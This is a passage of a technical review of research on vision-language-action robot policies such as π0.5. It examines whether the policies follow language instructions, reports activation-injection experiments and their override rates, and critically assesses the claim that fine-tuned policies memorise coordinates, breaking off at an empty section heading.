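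SmolVLA is the clearest exception. It completed 89.2% of the Object rollouts with the correct instruction and none without one. With the filler string, it failed in all 50 rollouts on five Object tasks, compared with 46 successes with the real instruction. On easy MetaWorld tasks, however, the same architecture's success rate fell by only three percentage points when the instruction was removed. SmolVLA can therefore complete some tasks without an instruction, but its LIBERO version evidently learned to depend on one.

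A weaker rule fits all these results. If the scene identifies the task in the training data, a policy can learn to rely on the scene alone, the instruction alone, or both, because each strategy predicts the demonstrated movements. Details of the architecture and training determine which one it learns. If the scene doesn't identify the task, only a policy that uses the instruction can succeed.

The larger drop on hard MetaWorld tasks, from 62% to 41%, only weakly supports either version. A difficult task can still have an obvious goal. Hard tasks may also leave less room for error, so any disturbance of the input would cause more failures there.

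### Wrong names and "do not"

Removing the instruction takes away both the object's name and any sign that the policy should do something with the object, while using the wrong name takes away only the correct name. On the Object suite, X-VLA succeeded 60% to 90% of the time with wrong names, depending on the wording, and 60% with no instruction, so the sentence seems to have helped even though it named the wrong object. GR00T N1.5 did worse with a wrong name (50%) than with no instruction (70%). The wrong name may have drawn the robot towards another object, but the success rate can't confirm that.

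The revised study leaves the wrong-object results for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT blank. The earlier manuscript reported 74.2% for π0.5 on the Object suite and 76.7% on the Goal suite. These figures are poor evidence because they appeared beside the null-prompt results that the revision replaced.

The negation test is easier to interpret. When Grant and colleagues told the robot not to do a task, it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts (96.7%). The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 83% to 99%.

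A policy that picks up the bowl when told "Don't pick up the bowl" may still be responding to the verb and the object name in the sentence. The training data also explain the result. Every demonstration shows a robot carrying out its instruction, so the data contain no examples of a robot holding still because someone has forbidden an action. An operator therefore could not rely on words to stop such a robot.

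### Where the hand ends up

Success rates don't show where the robot went, so Grant and colleagues also analysed the final position of π0.5's gripper. They kept the scene fixed, changed the object name in the instruction and used an analysis of variance to test whether the final position depended on the name. This test compares the differences between groups of rollouts with the variation within each group. The table gives the share of the total variance in final position that is associated with the name.

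| Suite | Object names | Rollouts | Share of variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 11 | 220 | 5.7% | 0.247 |
| Goal | 10 | 180 | 1.6% | 0.973 |
| Spatial | 6 | 60 | 16.9% | 0.067 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the name had no effect. None of the three p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to engage with the task, but that the name does not determine where the robot goes.

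However, a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. With six names and 60 rollouts, chance would produce an average share of about 8.5%, and the Spatial share is twice that. The researchers describe the test as underpowered, meaning it had too few rollouts to detect a moderate effect reliably. A confidence interval in centimetres would be more useful, because it would show how large a shift the data rule out.

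The gripper's final position is also a poor measure of which object the robot chose. In the Object suite, the robot puts the item into a basket, and in the Spatial suite it puts a bowl on a plate, so after a completed rollout the gripper is near the basket or the plate regardless of which object it picked up. Its position at the first grasp would be a better measure.

The Goal suite avoids part of this problem because its tasks end in different places. But changing only the object name leaves the verb and the destination in the instruction, and these may be enough for the policy to recognise a task from training. The result shows at most that one noun has little influence when the other words match a familiar task.

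### Encoded, needed and followed

Three claims about language are easy to confuse in this research. The first is that the model encodes the instruction, meaning its activations change with the wording. The 99% probe accuracy from the previous section supports only this claim.

The null-prompt results only partly support another claim, that the policy needs an instruction to start acting on the task. They show a need for one on the Goal suite for all four models tested there, and on the Object suite for SmolVLA. The claim is too strong for π0.5, which completed almost a third of the Object rollouts and more than half of the Spatial ones without an instruction. A drop in success also doesn't show that the robot failed to start, because it may have started on the wrong task.

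The hardest claim to support is that the meaning of the instruction directs the movement. An experiment has to change the instruction in a fixed scene and show that the robot follows the new one. The ordinary Goal runs come close to this, because π0.5 completes more than 90% of them in the same scene, so different instructions must lead to different movements. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction of another Goal task, its success on the original task fell from 91.5% to 0% in 236 rollouts. On the Spatial suite, where the layout gives a clue to the task, success on the original task under another task's instruction was still 64.7%, although in only 34 rollouts.

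These results show that π0.5 uses language, but it may use each training sentence only as a label for one stored movement. Such a policy would follow all ten instructions but fail on an eleventh that combined the same words in a new way. Testing for this requires instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### New instructions after fine-tuning on one task

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, tested this on π0.5. They fine-tuned the broadly trained model on one task at a time, using 100 demonstrations in simulation or 80 on a real arm, all with the same instruction. Then they kept the scene the same and changed a word or two of the instruction, for example from "put right cup to box" to "put left cup to box". With the trained instructions, most versions of the policy succeeded in at least 16 of 20 trials. With the new ones, policies that had undergone standard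 fine-tuning tended to repeat the trained movement, which the researchers call lock-in.

They blame part of this on the visual encoder. Developers often fine-tune the backbone and the action expert through small added matrices, which limit how far these parts can change, but let the visual encoder change freely. Huang and colleagues argue that the encoder then drifts away from what it learned in its broad training, and that later parts of the network can't recover the lost information about objects. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

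$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_v$ stands for the encoder's current parameters, $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ for their values before fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty.

Their other remedy acts while the robot is running. At each flow-matching step, the model predicts one velocity with the trained instruction and another with the new one, and then exaggerates the difference:

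$$v = v_{\text{trained}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{trained}})$$

With $w = 1$, this is the prediction for the new instruction. Suppose the trained instruction gives a sideways velocity of 1.0 towards the right cup, and the new one gives 0.8. The robot would still go right with $w = 1$, but with $w = 10$ the velocity is 1.0 − 10 · 0.2 = −1.0, so it goes left.

The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials with new instructions. Guidance is the exaggeration step, and a frozen encoder is one that the researchers kept unchanged.

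| Change in the instruction | Free encoder, guidance | Penalised encoder, no guidance | Frozen encoder, guidance | Penalised encoder, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another mug colour | 9 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Two blocks swap roles | 7 | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| Another food item | 2 | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Upper, not lower, microwave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Right, not left, plate | 0 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Left, not right, cup | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
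| Door with the other label | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

With the penalty alone, the policy followed new object words in 15 to 18 of 20 trials. It had never carried out these instructions during fine-tuning, so it must have connected the new word with an object in the image rather than just using the sentence as a label for a stored movement. It never followed new position words without guidance.

The guidance results show how an instruction can be encoded without directing the movement. The word "left" changed the predicted velocity in a useful direction, but too weakly to overcome the trained habit. Guidance may simply push the robot away from the trained target, which would lead it to the other cup when there are two on the table. As a check, Huang and colleagues tried the meaningless instruction "put mug on write plate", and the robot went back to the trained plate. This is evidence against a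 simple push, but it comes from a single demonstration on one task.

The training data can explain why π0.5 followed ten instructions on the Goal suite but ignored "left" here. In the Goal demonstrations, the policy has to distinguish the instructions to predict the movement. Huang and colleagues trained each policy with a single instruction, so training did not require it to use the words.

The researchers' evidence for drift in the encoder is strongest for objects. The penalty also helped when they moved a moka pot outside its training positions, raising success from 4 to 16 of 20 trials. A frozen encoder, which cannot drift, succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials in the same test, which suggests that drift is not the whole problem. For new instructions, the researchers give no success counts for standard fine-tuning with neither remedy, so that comparison is incomplete.

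Grant and colleagues, by contrast, place the fault in the action pathway. The results for position words suggest that neither explanation is enough on its own. On these words, the penalty without guidance never succeeded, and neither did guidance with a free encoder, but the penalty and guidance together succeeded in 11 to 14 of 20 trials. The same fine-tuned policy may well have both faults.

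## Replaying the activations of one task during another

A changed instruction can affect every part of a network that processes it, so experiments with altered wording can't show which part redirects the robot. Activation injection keeps the images and instruction unchanged and overwrites the activations in chosen layers. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and replayed them while the policy attempted another. In π0.5, the movement then resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of rollouts. Interpreting this figure requires knowing which layers they overwrote and how they measured resemblance.

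### From one prediction to a whole rollout

The method extends activation patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi trace to a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of factual associations in GPT language models. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Italy with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from the French sentence, runs the model on the Italian one and overwrites one layer's activation at the country's name. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation carried information that decides the answer. The effect of patching layer $\ell$ is the difference between two scores:

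$$E_\ell = S_\ell^{\text{patched}} - S^{\text{unpatched}}$$

Each $S$ is a score for the output, such as the probability of "Paris". The first score comes from the Italian run with the saved activation inserted in layer $\ell$, and the second from the same run without it. Wulff and Cangelosi, who patched single recorded steps, used the flow-matching error as the score.

Grant and colleagues extended this to full rollouts:

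1. They ran the policy on a source task A with the correct instruction and saved the activations of a successful rollout at every step.
2. They started a destination task B.
3. At each step of B, they overwrote the chosen layers with the activations from the same step of A and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. The robot carried out the resulting actions, and the cameras recorded the new scene.

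Their equation for the overwriting step is

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in L_{\text{inject}}$$

where $H_t^{A,(\ell)}$ holds the vectors of layer $\ell$ at step $t$ of the source run, and $L_{\text{inject}}$ is the set of chosen layers.

When the two instructions have different numbers of tokens, the positions in the two runs don't line up, so Grant and colleagues overwrite only the 50 action-token positions and leave the image and instruction tokens unchanged. If the destination run lasts longer than the recording, injection stops and the policy continues on its own. This happened in fewer than 5% of rollouts, and excluding them changed π0.5's result on the Goal suite by at most one percentage point.

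### Why replaying the last layers nearly replays the actions

In π0.5, the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, which are the last two of its 18 layers (numbering starts at 0). *FailPatch* (2026), which describes a method for correcting π0.5's failures, reports that the 50 action-token vectors leaving the last layer, each with 1,024 numbers, go straight into a projection that produces the action output. If an experimenter overwrites all of these vectors, the current camera images can't influence the predicted velocity.

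The starting noise still can influence the action chunk, because flow matching adds its steps to that noise. If every velocity comes from the source run, the steps together add $a_{\text{source}} - \epsilon_{\text{source}}$, the difference between the source's action and its starting noise. The destination run starts from other noise, $\epsilon_{\text{dest}}$, so the result is

$$a = a_{\text{source}} + (\epsilon_{\text{dest}} - \epsilon_{\text{source}})$$

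In the one-number example from the first section, the noise was −0.6, the velocity was 1.0 and the action was 0.4. If the noise is 0.3 instead and the velocity stays the same, the action becomes 1.3. The network would normally predict a different velocity for the new noise, but the injection prevents this correction.

Grant and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulation. When they reused the source's noise as well as its activations, π0.5 produced exactly the source action. With two fresh draws of noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action vector's length of 1.03. Their simulated cross-task runs don't reuse the source's noise, so they contain this error. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which the runs in each comparison share generation noise and robot state.

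Injecting activations into π0.5's last layers with matched noise therefore amounts to replaying the source run's actions, so a high override rate for this model is largely due to where the activations are injected. Injecting them into an early expert layer would be more informative, because the later layers could still combine them with information about the current scene.

### The override rate

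To measure resemblance, the researchers compare the action during injection with the actions at the same step of two ordinary runs, one for each task. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two action vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let $\Delta_t$ be the cosine with the source action minus the cosine with the destination action. The override rate is

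$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > \tau \,\middle|\, |\Delta_t| > \tau\right], \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

A difference of 0.05 or less in either direction counts as a tie, and the rate leaves ties out.

For example, suppose each action has only two numbers. If the injected action is (3, 4), the source action is (4, 3) and the destination action is (0, 5), then the injected action's cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 with the source and 20/25 = 0.80 with the destination, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.16. The table gives five more invented steps.

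| Step | Cosine with source | Cosine with destination | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | source |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | source |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 | tie |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.03 | tie |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 | tie |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.35 | destination |

When ties are excluded, two of the three remaining steps favour the source, so the override rate is 67%. The tie-inclusive rate is the share of all steps with a positive difference, which here is three of six, or 50%.

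The formula compares single steps, but the published results count whole rollouts. In a follow-up experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues got one result per rollout by comparing the cosines of complete action sequences. They classified all 35 fully injected rollouts as source-like, even though the average cosine was only 0.55 with the source and 0.15 with the destination. The rate is therefore the share of rollouts that were closer to the source run than to the destination run, and these rollouts may still be quite different from the source. The unmatched noise probably lowered the cosines, since random errors reduce the similarity to both runs but rarely change which run is more similar over a long sequence.

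### Results in simulation

| Model | Injected rollouts | Destination task completed | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | With ties, by hand velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

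These results are from LIBERO. On the simulated WidowX arm, X-VLA still completed the destination task in 54.2% of rollouts. Grant and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the tasks.

The almost complete failure on the destination task is weak evidence that the source task took over, because these policies also failed in control experiments that injected random vectors. A stricter test would be whether the robot completed the source task, but the cross-task results don't include that count. In 68% to 80% of injected rollouts, an object from the destination scene moved by more than 5 mm.

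*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) did check whether the robot completed the injected task. At every policy call, the researchers replaced the information that the action-generating part receives from the backbone with information from another task's first image and instruction. In GR00T N1.7, success on the original task fell from 200 of 200 rollouts to none, but the robot never completed the injected task. Another architecture also failed to complete it. These failures are understandable, because the policy received the same outdated image throughout the rollout. When the researchers held the current observation fixed and changed only the task information for a single call, the action shifted as expected toward the injected task's demonstrated movement. The shift's average cosine similarity was 0.44 with that movement and 0.18 with the movements of other tasks.

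Injection can also improve success, which is stronger evidence because simply disrupting the model would not help a robot finish a task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied VLA-Adapter, a model that often fails when someone rephrases a familiar instruction. They ran it with both wordings under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the action-generating part, they replaced the language feature from the rephrased instruction with the one from the original. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. The model still received current image and robot-state inputs, so it could respond to the scene. Because both wordings described the same task, the experiment doesn't show that the activations of one task can make a robot complete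 another.

The tasks in a pair also often share a scene. At least 1,614 of the 1,968 π0.5 rollouts come from the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one table, so the source task's objects were present in most rollouts. Grant and colleagues, however, describe cross-task injection as pairing tasks from entirely different scenes.

### How far the ranking depends on the measure

X-VLA has the highest override rate when ties are excluded (99.8%), but 60% of its cases are ties by action cosine. With ties included, the rate falls to 39.5%, so hardly any of the ties lean towards the source. The gripper command, one of the seven numbers in an action, may explain the many ties. If both tasks require an open gripper at some step and the arm is moving little, that number can make all the actions look alike.

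A measure based on the hand's velocity avoids this problem because it depends only on how the hand moves. X-VLA's rate on this measure is 52.8% when ties are included, and ties make up 32.7% of cases. Without ties, the rate would be at most 78%, even if every positive difference were large enough to count.

The two measures support opposite conclusions for GR00T N1.5. By action cosine, 57.0% of rollouts resemble the source, but by hand velocity only 6.7% of the 180 rollouts with saved trajectories do, and at least 87% are clearly closer to the destination run. The action-cosine rate is 85.6% on Goal, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long. Grant and colleagues advise readers to compare models only within one measure, but they give no hand-velocity rate for π0.5, which makes it difficult to compare with GR00T N1.5.

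π0.5 has only 0.3% ties, so its rate hardly depends on how one treats them. OpenVLA-OFT's rate falls from 96.4% to 77.9% with ties included. The paper is inconsistent about this model's measure. It lists action cosine in one place and says in another that the cosines come from the hand's velocity.

OpenVLA-OFT's figure also combines results from six kinds of injection: into layer 0, 8, 16, 24 or the last layer alone, or into all layers at once. The model's regression head takes only the last layer's activations as input and uses no random noise. Overwriting the last layer's action positions must therefore reproduce the recorded actions, as it does in π0.5 with matched noise. Separate rates for the earlier layers would show how much the effect depends on overwriting the head's input directly.

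The effect may be weaker in the middle of the network. *STAGE* (2026) patched layer 16 of the original OpenVLA in 100 examples, using activations from an instruction that named another target. The predicted action changed by 1.135 on average, almost as much as the 1.290 that the new instruction itself produced. But the action moved closer to the one for the new target in only 37% of examples. The test was preliminary and covered only single predictions, and OpenVLA's discrete action tokens make that model easier to disrupt than OpenVLA-OFT.

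The override rate varies less across suites in OpenVLA-OFT than in GR00T N1.5. Without ties, OpenVLA-OFT's rate ranges from 90.8% on Spatial to 100% on Goal. On Object, the model completed the destination task in 19.7% of injected rollouts despite an override rate of 97.0%. Grant and colleagues explain that the 97.0% describes the rollouts that left the destination task.

### Comparing the shapes of whole paths

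Even when the actions in two runs point in similar directions, small differences can add up and leave the hand in different places. Grant and colleagues therefore also compared the hand's whole paths in π0.5 using dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in speed. For example, if the hand's height is 0, 1, 2, 3 in one run and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 in another because the robot paused at the start, comparing the runs at equal times shows differences at most steps. Dynamic time warping matches the first run's 0 with both zeros in the second and gives a distance of 0.

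The standard algorithm builds up the best matching point by point:

$$D(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Here $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total distance for matching the first $i$ points of one path with the first $j$ points of the other. Grant and colleagues divide the final total by the number of matched pairs.

| Suite | Rollouts | Distance to source path | Distance to destination path | Distance between the two tasks' own paths | Closer to source |
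|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 270 | 0.105 | 0.232 | 0.190 | 90.7% |
| Spatial | 44 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.194 | 86.4% |
| Long | 24 | 0.338 | 0.225 | 0.361 | 45.8% |

Over all 338 rollouts, 87.0% were closer to the source by path and 98.5% by action cosine. On the Goal and Spatial suites, the two measures largely agree about which task the movement resembles. But the injected paths aren't close copies of the source path. On Goal, their average distance from it is more than half the distance between the two tasks' own paths. The unmatched noise may account for part of this distance. The comparison doesn't include the distance between two ordinary runs of the same task, which would show how much variation is normal.

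On the Long suite, the action cosine classifies 95.8% of rollouts as source-like, while the path comparison classifies fewer than half that way. Grant and colleagues argue that injection often cuts these rollouts short, which makes their paths look closer to a shorter destination run, and that there is no reason to doubt the cosine result. They may be right, but they don't report testing this, for example by cutting all paths to the same length. Errors also have more time to accumulate in a long task, so the hand could drift from the source path while each action still points roughly in the source's direction. With 24 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the path result runs from 28% to 65%.

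### Where the hook is

A hook is a piece of code that reads or replaces an activation while the model is running. In most of the models, Grant and colleagues placed it on the full layer output, which is the residual stream after the layer has added its contributions:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

SmolVLA's code runs the parts of each layer directly and bypasses the function that normally returns the layer's full output, so a hook on that function would have no effect. The researchers instead hooked the MLP, the small network that processes each token separately, and replaced only the last term in the sum that makes up the layer's output.

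One number in the residual stream might be 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 in the destination run and 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 in the source run. Replacing the full output gives the source's value of 8. Replacing only the MLP term, the last of the three, gives 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, which matches neither run. Information about the destination task still reaches the next layer through the other two terms.

In a draft for NeurIPS 2026, Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low override rate to the alternating attention layers in its expert, but the weaker intervention could explain the result just as well. Their attempts to restore a missing instruction in SmolVLA suggest that the choice of intervention matters. Replacing only MLP outputs in early layers succeeded in none of 50 rollouts, while replacing the residual stream at the instruction's positions succeeded in 44 of 50. They have not reported a cross-task experiment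 that replaces the residual stream in this way.

SmolVLA's figure is also an average over injections into the expert (78.6%) and the backbone (25.6%), while π0.5's comes from the expert alone. On MetaWorld, SmolVLA's override rate was only 12.4%, but those runs used the same limited hook.

Grant and colleagues list an override rate of 0% over ten rollouts for ACT, the small model without language input. The injected and ordinary runs produced bit-for-bit identical actions. If the policy had used the activations from a different task, at least the final digits of its actions would almost certainly have changed, so the injected values probably never reached the output. The listed success rate of 70% is ACT's normal rate on the same ten starting conditions.

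Grant and colleagues' general check of the hooks couldn't have caught such a problem. They ran each model with a hook that changed nothing and confirmed that the actions stayed the same, but a hook in code that the policy doesn't use would also pass this test. They acknowledge that ACT provides no cross-task evidence. Its 0% is best read as a missing result, since it doesn't show that a policy without language resists injection.

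## Whether the replay experiments show memorised positions

Grant and colleagues conclude from their replay experiments that fine-tuned VLAs move to positions stored from training rather than to where they see the object. This claim, called coordinate binding, would explain a common failure. In their example, a policy reliably puts a can of soup in a basket, but drops the can off the table when someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

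They don't set out the argument formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. During task B, the researchers replace the activations in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert with recordings from task A. The robot then moves as in task A.
2. Random vectors of the same size don't have this effect, so the content of the recording matters.
3. The robot keeps to task A's path even if task A's object is no longer there.
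4. The recorded activations therefore specify a path through fixed positions, and not a goal such as "go to the bowl".
5. The policy produces the same activations when it carries out task A normally.
6. So in normal operation, too, the policy follows a stored path and doesn't use the object's visible position.

The results support the first three steps well, though the conclusion about normal operation is weaker. A recording shows where the robot went, but the policy may have computed that path from the object's visible position during the recording.

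### Controls in simulation

Grant and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would push a policy into some familiar movement. They injected random vectors as large as the recorded activations, with a new random direction for each pass through the network. Over 200 rollouts on the Goal and Object suites, 45.5% resembled the source task more than the destination task, close to the 50% expected by chance. The source-like movement must therefore come from the content of the recording. This control can't show what kind of content it is, though. Replaying an operator's recorded joystick commands would also make the robot follow the old path, while random joystick commands would not.

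In this control, the policy still completed the destination task in 30% of the Goal rollouts with random vectors in the last layers. This is puzzling, because its images should no longer have influenced its actions. Perhaps the recordings ended before the time limit and the policy then finished the tasks by itself.

The recorded activations are also unusual for the destination task, and unusual activations can make a network behave unpredictably. The researchers measured how unusual they were with the Mahalanobis distance,

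$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. This is roughly a count of standard deviations from the average, taken over many dimensions at once. They estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from six Goal tasks and used the other four as sources. In layer 16, the injected activations had an average distance of 46.9, compared with 18.0 for normal ones. In layer 17, the figures were 34.4 and 16.7. Grant and colleagues argue that this distance can't explain the source-like movement, because random vectors are at least as far from normal and don't produce it. The argument is reasonable, although they give no distance for the random vectors.

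The injected steps usually produced source-like movement even when replayed in random order. On nine pairs of Goal tasks, with 54 rollouts per condition, replaying the steps in their original order produced source-like movement in every rollout, and shuffling them did so in 87.0%. Using dynamic time warping to match the steps, so that both runs were at a similar stage of the movement, gave 94.4%. On three newly trained versions of π0.5, the rates were 98% to 100% in the original order, 67% to 69% with matching and 70% to 72% with shuffling.

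A robot that receives its steps in random order can't pick up an object and carry it to a target. The high override rate with shuffled steps therefore suggests that the rate measures the general direction of the movements, not whether the gripper visits particular positions. In LIBERO, each action is a change in the gripper's position, so the changes add up to about the same total in any order. Matching may have failed to help because it repeats some steps and skips others, which changes how far the gripper travels.

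### Partial doses and less training data

In a further experiment, Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded activations with the live ones:

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{source}}$$

They ran seven pairs of Goal tasks, with five rollouts per pair at each dose $\alpha$.

| Dose $\alpha$ | Source-like rollouts | Destination task completed | Mean cosine with source | Mean cosine with destination |
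|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The recording still affected the movement at 0.5, so the researchers conclude that it biases the movement by degrees rather than acting as a switch that needs full replacement.

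However, the doses probably understate the strength of the intervention, because the researchers applied the mixture in two successive layers. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives from layer 16, the live share after both layers is $(1-\alpha)^2$, so a dose of 0.25 leaves 56% of the live activation and a dose of 0.5 leaves 25%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The robot changed tasks between these two doses, at about the point where the recording began to make up more than half of the mixture. Averaging two sets of motor commands could produce the same pattern without any stored coordinates.

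Similarity to the source peaks at a dose of 0.5 and then falls. The mismatched starting noise may explain this, since a policy that keeps some live activation can still correct part of the error.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They trained π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations from the Goal suite, for 6,000 steps each. All three versions completed at least 97 of 100 ordinary rollouts. With injection, all 54 rollouts of each version were source-like, compared with 1 of 54 without injection.

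The researchers infer that a tenfold change in the number of demonstrations doesn't affect coordinate binding. But this is weak evidence about memory, because overwriting the last layers should redirect any competent policy, probably including one with no stored positions. The researchers also predict that more diverse training data would make policies harder to override. If the injection only replays actions, diversity should make no difference in these layers, so testing a broadly trained policy could help to distinguish replayed actions from memorised positions.

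### The trial on a physical arm

The physical trial used a Universal Robots UR10e arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations in which people remotely operated the arm to perform seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts (76.2%).

The injection experiments used two of the tasks: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. The table shows how often the robot carried out the source task.

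| Condition | Block task injected during toy task | Toy task injected during block task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all 26 attempts with the toy task injected, the arm first reached for the toy. In the eight that didn't count as the source task, it failed to grip the soft toy and then moved elsewhere. A pure replay would have carried the empty gripper to the bowl, so the live policy may have regained control in these runs, perhaps because the recording had ended.

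The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With activations injected, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, 25 in each direction. It closed its gripper on air. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Moving an object by about a centimetre made the grasp fail.

For these runs, the researchers reused the recorded run's starting noise, because fresh noise had weakened the effect on the arm and exaggerated the gripper commands. In simulation, π0.5 produced exactly the source action when they reused both the starting noise and the last layers' activations. The physical arm should therefore have received the recorded run's commands, whatever its cameras showed. Replaying recorded motor commands would also have sent it to the old position in all 50 trials.

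The comparison without injection is more informative about the policy. When the researchers gave the policy the source instruction without injecting activations, the arm reached the displaced object, but they don't report how many such trials they ran. They infer that the coordinate locking "belongs to the injected program". This is a much narrower claim than the one in their conclusion, that fine-tuned VLAs learn coordinate-bound motor programs.

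### Why a policy that tracks its object would give the same result

A toy example shows why the injection results can't settle whether a policy has memorised positions. Suppose a policy moves a hand along a line, and its only rule is to cover half the remaining distance to the visible object at each step. This policy tracks the object perfectly and stores no positions.

The hand starts at 0, the object is at 16 cm, and each command moves the hand half the remaining distance. The first four commands are 8, 4, 2 and 1 cm, which bring the hand to 15 cm. An experimenter records these commands in the policy's last layer, moves the object to 32 cm and replays them. The hand goes to 15 cm again, 17 cm short of the object. Without injection, the commands would have been 16, 8, 4 and 2 cm, and the hand would have reached 30 cm.

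By contrast, a policy that has memorised the position covers half of the remaining distance to the 16 cm mark at each step, wherever the object is.

| Policy | Object at 16 cm, no injection | Object at 32 cm, no injection | Object at 32 cm, recording injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the visible object | 15 cm | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| Moves to a memorised position | 15 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm |

A policy that memorised positions and one that tracks its object would end up in the same place under injection, so the injected run can't distinguish them. They would differ only when the object has moved and no activations are injected. In that condition, the policy on the UR10e behaved like one that tracks its object, at least over 10 to 15 cm.

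This objection to coordinate binding is an analysis, not a published finding. Only Wulff and Cangelosi appear to have published a response to the injection results, which they call complementary to their own patching experiments. They discuss the role of language but not whether the policy stores positions.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that interpreting patching experiments involves many subtleties. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) replaced a language model's whole residual stream at one layer after another. This revealed only the latest layer at which the replacement still worked, not which parts of the network had brought in the information. Similarly, replacing activations in π0.5's last layers shows that the movement is fixed by that point, but not whether the earlier layers computed it from the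 image or retrieved it from memory.

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar result. Injecting features from a different task into the final block of VLA-Adapter shifted the predicted action towards that task. The paper concludes that all task information passes through this block, a conclusion that requires no claim about stored positions.

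### The strongest reply

A defender of coordinate binding could restrict the claim to the action expert. On this view, the policy selects a path based on the scene and then follows it without checking whether the object is still there. Such a policy could reach an object that had moved before the run started, as on the UR10e, and still be unable to correct its path later. The injected recording would contain the selected path.

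This is a coherent hypothesis, but π0.5 computes each new chunk from new images, so it has the information to correct its path. To test whether it does, researchers could start an ordinary run, move the object after the first chunk and record where the hand goes. Grant and colleagues don't report such a test.

The defender could also point to OpenVLA-OFT. Its override rate on the Goal suite, excluding ties, was 100% over 270 rollouts, and a sixth of these used injection into layer 0 alone. If those injections left the image tokens unchanged, the 31 later layers could still have used the current scene, so these rollouts would be better evidence than ones in which the last layers were overwritten.

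But the Goal tasks share one scene, with the objects in much the same places. If the injection conveyed only the goal of opening the middle drawer, and the policy then found the drawer by sight, the hand would still follow almost the same path as in the recording. Distinguishing this from a memorised position would require moving the source object before injecting into early layers, then checking whether the hand goes to the old position or the new one.

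Another observation from the UR10e trial supports stored positions. After the injected recording ended and the policy was controlling the arm again, the arm repeated fragments of its training tasks at the positions from training. The researchers don't report how often this happened or whether there were objects at those positions. If there were, the policy may have been reaching for things it could see.

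### Failures without injection

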